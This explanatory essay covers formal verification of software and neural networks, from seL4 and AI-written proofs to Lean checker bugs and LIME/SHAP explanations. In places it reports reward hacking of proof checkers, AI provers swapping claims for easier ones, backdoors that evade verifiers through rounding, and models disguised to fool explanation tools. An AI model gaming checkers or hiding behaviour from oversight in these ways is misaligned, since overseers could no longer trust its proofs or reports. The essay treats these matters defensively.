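A program that looks up a name in a sorted list can start in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat. If low and high are the first and last positions still in play, it calculates

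mid = (low + high) / 2

and rounds down. A specification for this step is that whenever 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the result satisfies low ≤ mid ≤ high. The proof is short. Since low is no larger than high, their sum is at least 2 × low and at most 2 × high, so half of it lies between low and high. Rounding down cannot take it below low, which is a whole number.

Real proofs can have millions of steps, so engineers write them in a formal language and run a checker, a program that rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones. Checking a proof is routine even though finding one is hard. The checker's core can be small, and its result doesn't depend on who found the proof.

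The proof above is sound, yet the program can fail. Computers often store whole numbers in 32 bits, where the largest possible value is 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.5 billion and high is 1.6 billion, the sum wraps round to −1,194,967,296, and the program halves it and looks for the name at position −597,483,648. In a well-known programming book, Jon Bentley had proved the correctness of a search program that had this flaw. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that Java's standard library had contained the same mistake for about nine years.

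The proof's model of the computer was wrong because it used ordinary arithmetic. A checker that modelled 32-bit arithmetic would have rejected the proof. It would accept a proof for code that computes the midpoint as low + (high − low) / 2, which never goes above high.

### Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines

The historical baseline is seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. A kernel is the part of the system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4's code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of code. At that pace, one person verifies about two lines of code per working day.

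The verification work found 144 defects in the C code, after testing had found 16. But the 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled code on one type of processor, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct there.

The specification was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code, so anyone who wanted to know what the proof guaranteed still had a lot to read. Researchers later proved that the specification stops programs from altering or reading one another's data without permission. A buyer can read the shorter statements of these properties instead, but they do not cover timing leaks, and seL4 needed a separate defence against Meltdown on Intel processors.

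### 123 libraries

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because a checker rejects any nonsense and the model can try again. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code, then new, could complete many complex steps but still needed an expert to manage the project. AI systems have since taken over much more of the work. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, they verified 1,276 translations, a task Theorem estimates would have taken 2.5 person-years.

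Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project so far. In October, Anthropic and Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes software, running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

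Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to one entry point of a library. Claude turned these tests into specifications. A specification requires that the program not crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, rather than only on the inputs someone tried. If the limit were 1,000 bytes, the number of possible inputs would have more than 2,400 digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

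Claude then wrote proofs about the compiled code for RISC-V, a type of processor, and a separate program called Rocq checked them. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and total about 180 million lines, 900 times the length of seL4's. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines.

No valid proof can show that a program never crashes if some input crashes it, so the work also exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One was a counter that could drop below zero and make a decompression program write outside its memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of almost 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude fixed such bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

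These proofs establish much less about each program than seL4's does. An image decoder could turn every photograph into a grey square and still satisfy a specification that only forbids memory errors. Anthropic notes elsewhere that bugs in a program's logic rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Such logic bugs include the Caliptra flaw that let a chip run unverified firmware and a macOS flaw, described by Help Net Security, that could let a local user take ownership of files not covered by one of the system's safeguards.

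The proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, contain all their library code in a single file, and run in a mathematical model of Linux. Real servers usually do many things at once, and most have x86 or Arm processors. A proof about the RISC-V version of a library does not automatically apply to the x86 version, because the two are compiled separately.

### From the proof to the running program

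Proving properties of compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, where Thompson hid his attack. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as a reason to verify compiled code, and presents a proof of a complete x86 program running on Linux. Google DeepMind has done similar work on the encryption library of the messaging app Signal, compiled for Arm. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to write 1.2 million lines about the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million lines connecting the specification to the individual instructions.

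We still have to trust the description of the processor and the operating system. A recent verification of xv6, a small operating system for teaching, uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal description of RISC-V. Unlike a description of a single program, a processor description can be shared by every proof about that processor, so many people have a reason to examine it and a correction helps them all.

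Software that runs underneath the proved program can fail too. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. In April 2026 the programming blogger at kirancodes.me put it through 105 million fuzzing runs, which found no bugs in the proved code but two outside the proofs. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in the C++ code that Lean programs need to run.

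The link between proof and code is much weaker when an AI system reads a program, writes its own mathematical model of it, and proves things about the model. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude to model the part of etcd, a widely used database, that keeps several copies in agreement. Claude produced essentially the model from the appendix of the paper that introduced the method etcd uses. This model passed every check but had little to do with etcd itself. Models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code.

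Category Labs, which is verifying its Monad blockchain, also found that a proof about a design can miss errors where the code departs from that design. These models are still good for finding bugs, because anyone can confirm a suspected bug in the real program. But a successful proof about the model is weak evidence that the program is correct.

### The false proof that Lean accepted

A checker can also be wrong, as Lean's was in the summer of 2026. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof with no missing steps, and Lean accepted it even though it was invalid.

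In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' explanation of the fault. Lean lets users define new types of data, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. To check a nested definition like this, Lean's core built a simplified version and checked that instead. The simplified version left out any part of the definition that had no effect on the data, so the core never checked that part. Kumar's proof put a meaningless expression in such a part and used it to derive a contradiction. In logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" that any program was secure.

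On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day.

Someone writing an honest proof would have been very unlikely to run into this bug, because Lean's ordinary input system rejects the meaningless expression. The author of a false proof had to bypass that system and send the definition straight to the core, but anyone who knew about the bug could do this every time. That is a serious concern if an AI system writes the proofs. Developers train such systems by rewarding proofs that the checker accepts, and a search for anything the checker will accept can find a bug in the checker.

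The usual precaution is to run a second, independently written checker. Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean. That version did examine the neglected part of the definition, but an unrelated bug made it accept the expression there. Nanoda's developer had already fixed that bug by the time Kumar published. Kumar thinks the disproof hit both bugs by coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the original bug because its developers had copied that part of the design.

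If two checkers each wrongly accepted one proof in a thousand, and their errors were unrelated, both would wrongly accept only one in a million. That calculation does not apply to an attacker who looks for a flaw in each checker and combines them in one proof. A second checker still makes deception harder, as long as people keep both up to date. Lean (2026) recommends this to anyone who might receive malicious proofs, since the exploit also worked against Comparator, its recommended tool for checking such proofs.

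People found more bugs once they were looking. Lean (2026) had already fixed a less serious one on July 22, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's August release notes list three further bugs that could let false proofs through, one of which also affected Comparator. The developers keep Kumar's trick as a public test, Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, in which 15 of 19 programs reject the false proof. The only ones that accept it are an old official version and a program that reads proofs without checking them.

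In September a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appeared. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces it to a fault in a Lean function that extracts pieces of text, not in Lean's core this time. The proof relied on the result of running compiled code, so Lean's compiler also had to be correct.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, which seL4's developers used. These bugs are a good reason to keep the core small, as Anderson advised for reference monitors, but not to give up on proofs. Engineers can run every existing proof through a repaired checker, whereas nobody can repeat millions of hours of code review after discovering that the reviewers had all missed the same kind of bug.

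### What people still have to read

Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code without one. Tests of C compilers support this view. Regehr (2026) reports that a C compiler written by Claude mistranslated 14 of 101 test programs randomly generated by a tool called Csmith. Regehr and colleagues (2011) had used Csmith to test CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, for six years of processor time and found no mistranslations by its proved parts. Few of CompCert's users have read its code, and with the proof they have little need to.

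Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as too much for any human to digest. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told reporters that he trusts the checker but does not yet understand the proof (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). When Claude produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic confirmed that the statement Claude had proved matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library. That statement takes one line, so people can check that Claude proved the right thing without reading the other 13 million lines.

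Few programs have such a short specification. Compression looks like one of them, since the obvious requirement is

decompress(compress(x)) = x

for every file x. But a program that returns every file unchanged, without making it any smaller, also meets this requirement. So does one that compresses files properly and sends a copy of each to a stranger, unless the specification also covers what the program sends.

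AI systems make mistakes like this when they write specifications. Tolmach and Klaus cite a 2026 study in which researchers gave a model the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model's formal version restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In another study they cite, an AI agent got 89.5% of its formal statements past Lean's basic checks, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a model may replace a claim with one that is easier to prove.

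People therefore have to read the specification, and noticing what is missing takes skill. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the definitions people had to trust was harder than producing the proofs. The aviation accidents that Bloomfield and Rushby describe were caused by dangerous requirements, not by software that failed to meet them. A reader of the code may also notice something that nobody thought to forbid, such as the experimental code in OpenSSH that strangers could reach before logging in.

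For a port like Bun's, the old program can serve as the specification, because the new one should behave the same way. Theorem used this idea in *lf-lean*, where software generated the definition of a correct translation. But a proof for Bun would be hard because Bun is about 60 times the size of seL4 and does many things at once, and even a perfect port would preserve the original's bugs. An easier check is to run both versions on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This catches many differences but doesn't prove that there are none.

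Rust also provides a limited guarantee, because its compiler rejects code that could cause most kinds of memory error, except in passages that programmers mark as unsafe. This is an advantage over unchecked code, but the compiler is far larger than the core of a proof checker, and Help Net Security reports that Claude found previously undisclosed bugs in it. The unsafe passages are an obvious place for human reviewers to start, along with the code that handles passwords, files and network connections.

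DeepMind's Signal project divided the work similarly. Its agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review, and Lean checked the proofs. People who choose that 1% well can leave the rest to the checker, but when agents choose it, someone has to make sure they haven't left out an assumption the proof depends on.

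## What can be proved about a neural network?

A neural network is also a simple program, made of multiplications, additions and a function such as ReLU. Engineers can therefore try to prove things about the network itself, as well as the code around it. The proofs are difficult because of how the units combine, as even a network with two units shows.

### A network with two units

Suppose a network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and calculates

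h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 3. The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. h₂ has the same range, so y is at most 4.

That is true, but it doesn't prove the claim. The real maximum is 2. Interval arithmetic allows h₁ and h₂ to reach 2 together, but h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ only when x₂ is −1.

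The engineer can do better by splitting the problem into cases. Each unit is either on, when it passes its sum along unchanged, or off, when it outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the network is an ordinary formula:

| h₁ | h₂ | y | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

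Every input belongs to one of these cases, so y never exceeds 2, and the claim is proved.

There is also a cheaper proof. When a sum s lies between −2 and 2, max(0, s) is never above the straight line s/2 + 1. Using that line for both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This works without splitting because the line keeps the x₂ term, which then cancels, but it would not prove that y stays below 2.5. Proving that requires splitting, though three cases are enough. If h₁ is off, y equals h₂, which interval arithmetic already limits to 2, so only the case where h₁ is on needs a second split.

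### Why large networks are hard

A network with n units can have 2ⁿ on/off patterns, which is a 91-digit number for 300 units. ARC's method divides the inputs into regions, and the number of regions grew in the same way.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the difficulty is not just a failure of ingenuity. They showed that any 3-SAT problem can be turned into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of conditions, each of the form "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one unit can check a condition with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃:

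1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result for each condition is 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 if none is. The results for 50 conditions add up to 50 only if all the conditions hold. So a tool that could always decide quickly whether a network's output can reach 50 could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check, here by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that finds answers quickly for every large problem. Many practical problems are easier than the worst ones. Modern tools calculate bounds first, as in the example with straight lines, and split on a unit only where the bounds are too loose.

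### Collision avoidance for drones

The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers built a table that scores each piece of advice in 120 million situations, which differ in the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are at the same height, and the previous advice. In flight, the system looks up the nearest situation in the table and picks the advice with the best score.

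In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) wanted to replace the table because it was too large for the computers already certified for aircraft, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. The table took up more than two gigabytes, even after designers had thinned it out by a factor of 180. Decision trees, a more readable kind of learned model, still gave the wrong advice in over 6% of situations at sizes of up to 100 megabytes.

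A neural network trained to reproduce the scores needed only 2.4 megabytes. With ordinary training, it matched the table's turning advice only 72–74% of the time, so Julian and colleagues added a larger penalty for errors that could change which advice scored best. That raised the figure to 90–94%. In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures because it smoothed the jumps between neighbouring entries. The designers later divided the work among 45 small networks with 300 units each, which was faster.

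A table has a finite number of entries, so engineers can check them all. A network also gives answers for everything in between, and simulations cannot cover that. Katz and colleagues built a program called Reluplex to fill the gap. It looks for an input that violates a stated property, and the property holds if no such input can exist. They wrote down ten properties and tried each on between one and 45 of the networks:

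- Reluplex proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead.
- It proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left.
- For a distant and much slower aircraft, it proved a limit on the "clear of conflict" score in 41 networks, which took about 110 hours in total. It ran out of time on the other four.
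- In one network it found an input where the advice contradicted the table. The developers planned to retrain the network.

Another property was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. It failed in 35 of the 36 networks for which Reluplex reached an answer. The networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice, and the team later decided that this made their behaviour acceptable, so the fault was in the specification.

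None of this proved that the aircraft would not collide. Each property concerns one piece of advice at one moment, but a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that a safety guarantee has to include the aircraft's motion. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), researchers have since proved such guarantees for simplified, open-source versions of the system. But *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pointed out that nobody had yet proved that the 45 original networks would prevent every collision.

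*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) worked backwards from dangerous positions and found that the collision-avoidance networks could lead an aircraft into them. In one encounter, another aircraft approaches from behind, and the networks repeatedly advise a weak right turn, then a strong one, while the distance falls from about 4,200 feet to under 1,800. A right turn may be reasonable advice at each of those moments, so proving a property about a single moment would not reveal the problem.

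The networks were an early research prototype, and ACAS Xu itself was designed around the tables. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a current proposal to combine the two, using a network to save space and a lookup table for provable correctness. The hybrid is meant to meet European aviation requirements by design. In an earlier version, the table took up less space than the network.

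### What the tools can prove now

Developers of verification tools have held an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, or 94%. It found 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It bounds each unit's output with straight lines, much as in the small example, adjusts their slopes to get the tightest result, and splits the problem into cases when those bounds are not enough.

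The tools have improved enormously since Reluplex. One called PyRAT proved the property about a distant, slower aircraft for all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex had run out of time. It took less than three seconds for each, not counting start-up. But the overall figure of 94% depends on which problems people submit, and almost a third of them concern tiny networks that classify sentences. A selection of α,β-CROWN's results gives a better picture:

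| Task | Parameters per network | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules about advice in stated situations | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | Similar sentences get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Power grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | Limits hold to within a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
| Small pictures, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 160 of 200 |
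| Small pictures, transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 123 of 200 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | Selected pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 of 18 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The transformers, which have the same general design as large language models, were harder to verify than a photograph classifier about 2,000 times their size. The people who submitted them had removed the easy problems, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Yet these transformers had only two or three layers, classified about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly and were tiny compared with a large language model.

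### When the tools disagree

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a tool's result that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. Verification tools also have bugs. In a 2026 competition, one unfinished tool gave 955 incorrect or unsupported answers, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. The other twelve tools gave 180 in total, including one from the winner and none from five of the others.

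These counts include only errors that someone could detect. On the small transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may have a better method, but the organisers had little chance of catching a false proof because the problems' designers had removed nearly all the pictures for which they could find a counterexample. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition.

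Two sets of problems address this because their designers know the answers in advance. One set contains counterexamples that the usual attacks are unlikely to find. The winner made its only error in that set, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, made eight errors there in 60 problems.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, is an example of the AI-written code discussed in the previous section. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write it over two months. It gave no incorrect answers, which is encouraging, but this is evidence from testing rather than proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

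### Pedestrians, sentences and small changes

Even a perfect verification tool would need a specification to check against. People could write one for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A self-driving car should recognise every picture of a pedestrian, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. "Harmful" is even harder to define, because whether a language model's answer is harmful can depend on who asked and what they intend to do with it.

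Researchers therefore prove properties that stand in for the ones they want. The most common is robustness, which means that no change smaller than a set size alters the label the model gives a particular picture. Proving this rules out adversarial inputs made by such changes to that picture. But a model that gives every picture the same label is also robust, so researchers also report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly and for which they can prove robustness.

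The competition includes models trained to make such proofs possible. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to about 3% of each pixel's range, one of them labels 57% of unaltered pictures correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35%. The best models on RobustBench, which uses attacks of the same size but doesn't require a proof, label about twice that share correctly under attack. So a developer who insists on a proof currently has to accept a much less accurate model.

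Even then, the proof covers very little of what can go wrong. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by far more than 3%, and a shift in the camera's position changes almost all of them. One set of problems in the competition covers camera movement, but only movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. The guarantee also applies only to pictures that someone has checked, and nobody can check the pictures a camera will take in the future.

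Another approach uses a second network to describe the inputs. In one group of problems, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Researchers attached a network that generates the camera images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, so tools can prove a lot about it. But the proof does not cover fog or parked trucks if the generator never produces images of them.

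The sentence problems have a similar weakness. Some concern a classifier that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Researchers reworded each question in many ways, used a language model to turn each version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The tool has to prove that every point in the box gets the right label. The full set, which also includes medical questions, has 1,080 boxes, of which 418 passed and 662 failed. A failure may not matter, because the mislabelled point may not correspond to any real sentence. New rewordings can also fall outside a box that passed, where the proof does not cover them.

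### Rounding errors

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The order of additions therefore matters:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Different chips add numbers in different orders, so rounding can make the same network give slightly different outputs on each. Rounding can also affect verification tools. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their precautions against errors did not guarantee correct results.

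In 2025 the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports two sets of results. The tools gave 62 incorrect answers in total when counterexamples had to violate the property exactly, and 495 when they could miss by up to a millionth. The increase came mostly from one tool that estimates its bounds from samples.

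The 2026 rules specify which software checks counterexamples. If a counterexample narrowly fails to violate the property when run in that software, the tool that found it and a tool that claimed to have proved the property both get full points. This is sensible for a competition, but an engineer approving a flight controller needs to know which answer is right for the chip in the aircraft.

Accidental rounding errors are usually tiny, so engineers can often deal with them by proving a property with a margin for error, but an attacker can make rounding errors large. In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks with a backdoor that a leading verifier failed to detect, because it depended on rounding errors that the verifier's calculations did not reproduce. They also found that very small changes to the weights defeat this attack. Some tools, including PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary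 processor, allow for rounding in their proofs, though the calculation they analyse must still match the one the deployed system performs.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes extending proof from individual networks to the effects of an AI system on the world. It calls for three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings respond to its actions
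- a safety specification, which says what effects are unacceptable
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee may be a proof, or it may be a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The later work on ACAS Xu is a small version of this. Its world model is the equations for how two aircraft move, its specification is that they must not come too close, and its verifier calculates which positions they can reach. This work found a danger that the ten properties had missed, which is a good argument for including the world model.

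Progress so far has mostly been on control problems of about this size. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach. In the 2026 competition, two tools solved all 80 problems about whether a controller keeps a small simulated drone stable. But the world model in those problems is a neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion in two dimensions. If a real drone moves differently in a gust of wind, the proofs do not apply to it.

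Critics think this problem gets much worse as the goals become more ambitious. Andrew Dickson, a software engineer, argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, not the world, and that the threats people fear most, such as engineered diseases, involve biology too complicated to model accurately enough.

According to the proposal, a world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires, and designers can make cautious assumptions where they are unsure. For example, they can assume that another pilot may make any turn the aircraft is physically capable of, instead of predicting what the pilot will do. This works well when physics sets the limits. It is much less promising for a system that gives people advice, because a cautious model would have to allow for almost anything that someone might do with an answer, and the only system that designers could certify might be one that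 never answers. Guaranteed Safe AI therefore looks realistic for controllers with a narrow job, but it is still a research programme for general assistants.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

The tools in the competition do not use an explanation of why a network works. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether an explanation would help. They trained very small transformers to pick the largest number in a list and tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each model.

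One way to do this is to run the model on every possible list. If the lists contain four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ of them, or about 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy, but it quickly becomes impossible as the lists get longer.

Suppose researchers instead discover that the model does the task by giving the most weight to the largest number, then copying whichever number has the most weight. They can use the model's parameters to prove that larger numbers get more weight and that the copying works. They can then group lists that share features, such as their largest number, and check only the worst case in each group. This takes far fewer calculations, so the proof is shorter.

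The result also tests the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is still true but weak, perhaps only "at least 0%". Gross and colleagues found that the better an explanation matched the model, the closer the guarantee came to the real accuracy.

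They also found a serious obstacle. Trained weights never follow the explanation exactly, and the leftover differences have no apparent pattern. In practice most of them cancel out, but a short proof cannot cover them one by one. It has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer, and these pessimistic assumptions add up from step to step. One possible remedy is to estimate the differences' typical effect instead of assuming the worst. This is close to the standard ARC set for its tiny networks, but it would not give a proof.

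The experiments covered only single-layer transformers that lacked some parts language models normally have. They also concerned average accuracy. If a model were proved right on at least 95% of lists, it could still be wrong on up to 5%, and an attacker could exploit those errors.

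## Can interpretability research make a learned model understood well enough?

Gross and colleagues had to know how their tiny transformers worked before they could write short proofs about them. Interpretability researchers seek that kind of knowledge. Some design models that people can read from the start, while others explain an opaque model's individual decisions from outside or study its internals to find out how it works. Designers of a critical system need to know what the model will never do, and a plausible explanation of one decision does not establish that.

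### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, developers should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Many US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. An algorithm called CORELS searched records from Broward County, Florida, and produced a complete model with three rules:

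1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

In all other cases it predicts no arrest. On the Broward County records, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS finds such a model by looking for the list of rules with the lowest value of

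share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to be worth including.

Anyone can work out what this model will never do, such as predict an arrest for a 40-year-old with three prior offences, and it is too small to hide a backdoor. Its weaknesses are just as easy to see. It predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record, and a judge who finds that unfair can object. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, the chance that a 130-entry form contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

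Rudin argues that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones when the inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as age or debt. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead, which performed as well as the opaque ones and won a prize. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Readable results helped much more, because they exposed data errors that the team could then correct.

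Rudin also suggests why this might happen so often. If many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. That is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

The argument is weaker for images. Rudin's colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from. People can read the final sum, but an ordinary neural network still computes the similarities, and an attacker could try to fool it.

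Nobody has built a readable language model nearly as capable as today's chatbots. OpenAI has trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, which makes the remaining connections easier to follow, but these are far less capable than its products. A bank should therefore try a readable model first for screening payments by amount, country and age of account, but it doesn't have that option for summarising invoices.

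### Explaining decisions from outside

A company that already has an opaque model can add a program that explains its decisions. Two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, never look inside the model. To explain why a model rejected a loan application, LIME works roughly as follows:

1. It makes many copies of the application and randomly changes details such as income, debt and age.
2. It runs the model on every copy.
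3. It finds a simple weighted sum of the details that gives nearly the same answers as the model, with the copies closest to the original counting most.
4. It reports the weights as scores for how much each detail mattered.

If changing the income often reverses the model's decision and changing the age never does, income gets a large score and age gets zero. SHAP also scores each input, but it uses a rule from game theory to make the scores add up to the difference between the model's answer in this case and its average answer.

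Rudin objects that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, since otherwise people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and users can't tell which. An explanation can also match the model's answers while being wrong about the reasons. In US crime data, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that uses race might predict COMPAS's scores well even if COMPAS ignores race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS depended on race.

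A dishonest company can also make the explanation wrong on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built an openly racist model that labelled every African American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. They then disguised it by exploiting the fact that randomly altered records look different from real ones. They trained a detector to tell the two apart and combined it with the racist model:

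- If the record looks real, predict from race.
- If the record looks altered, predict from an invented feature that has nothing to do with race.

The disguised model still made the racist prediction for real defendants, but LIME based its explanations mainly on predictions for altered records. In the Broward County test set, the invented feature replaced race as the most important feature in LIME's explanation for every defendant. The attack was less effective against SHAP. It removed race from first place for 84% of defendants, and the disguised model's predictions differed from the racist model's on 9% of real cases.

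Volkswagen used much the same trick in its diesel cars, whose software cut emissions when it detected a test. Researchers have proposed defences for LIME and SHAP, including *SHLIME* (2025). But if an explanation method uses inputs that look unusual, the model's builder can still try to detect those inputs.

An honest developer can still use these tools to notice that a model is relying on an irrelevant feature, such as the snow behind a bear. For security, though, they have the same weakness as testing, because they depend on the model's outputs for a sample of inputs. Someone who wants to rule out a disguise has to look inside the model.

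### Taking a model apart

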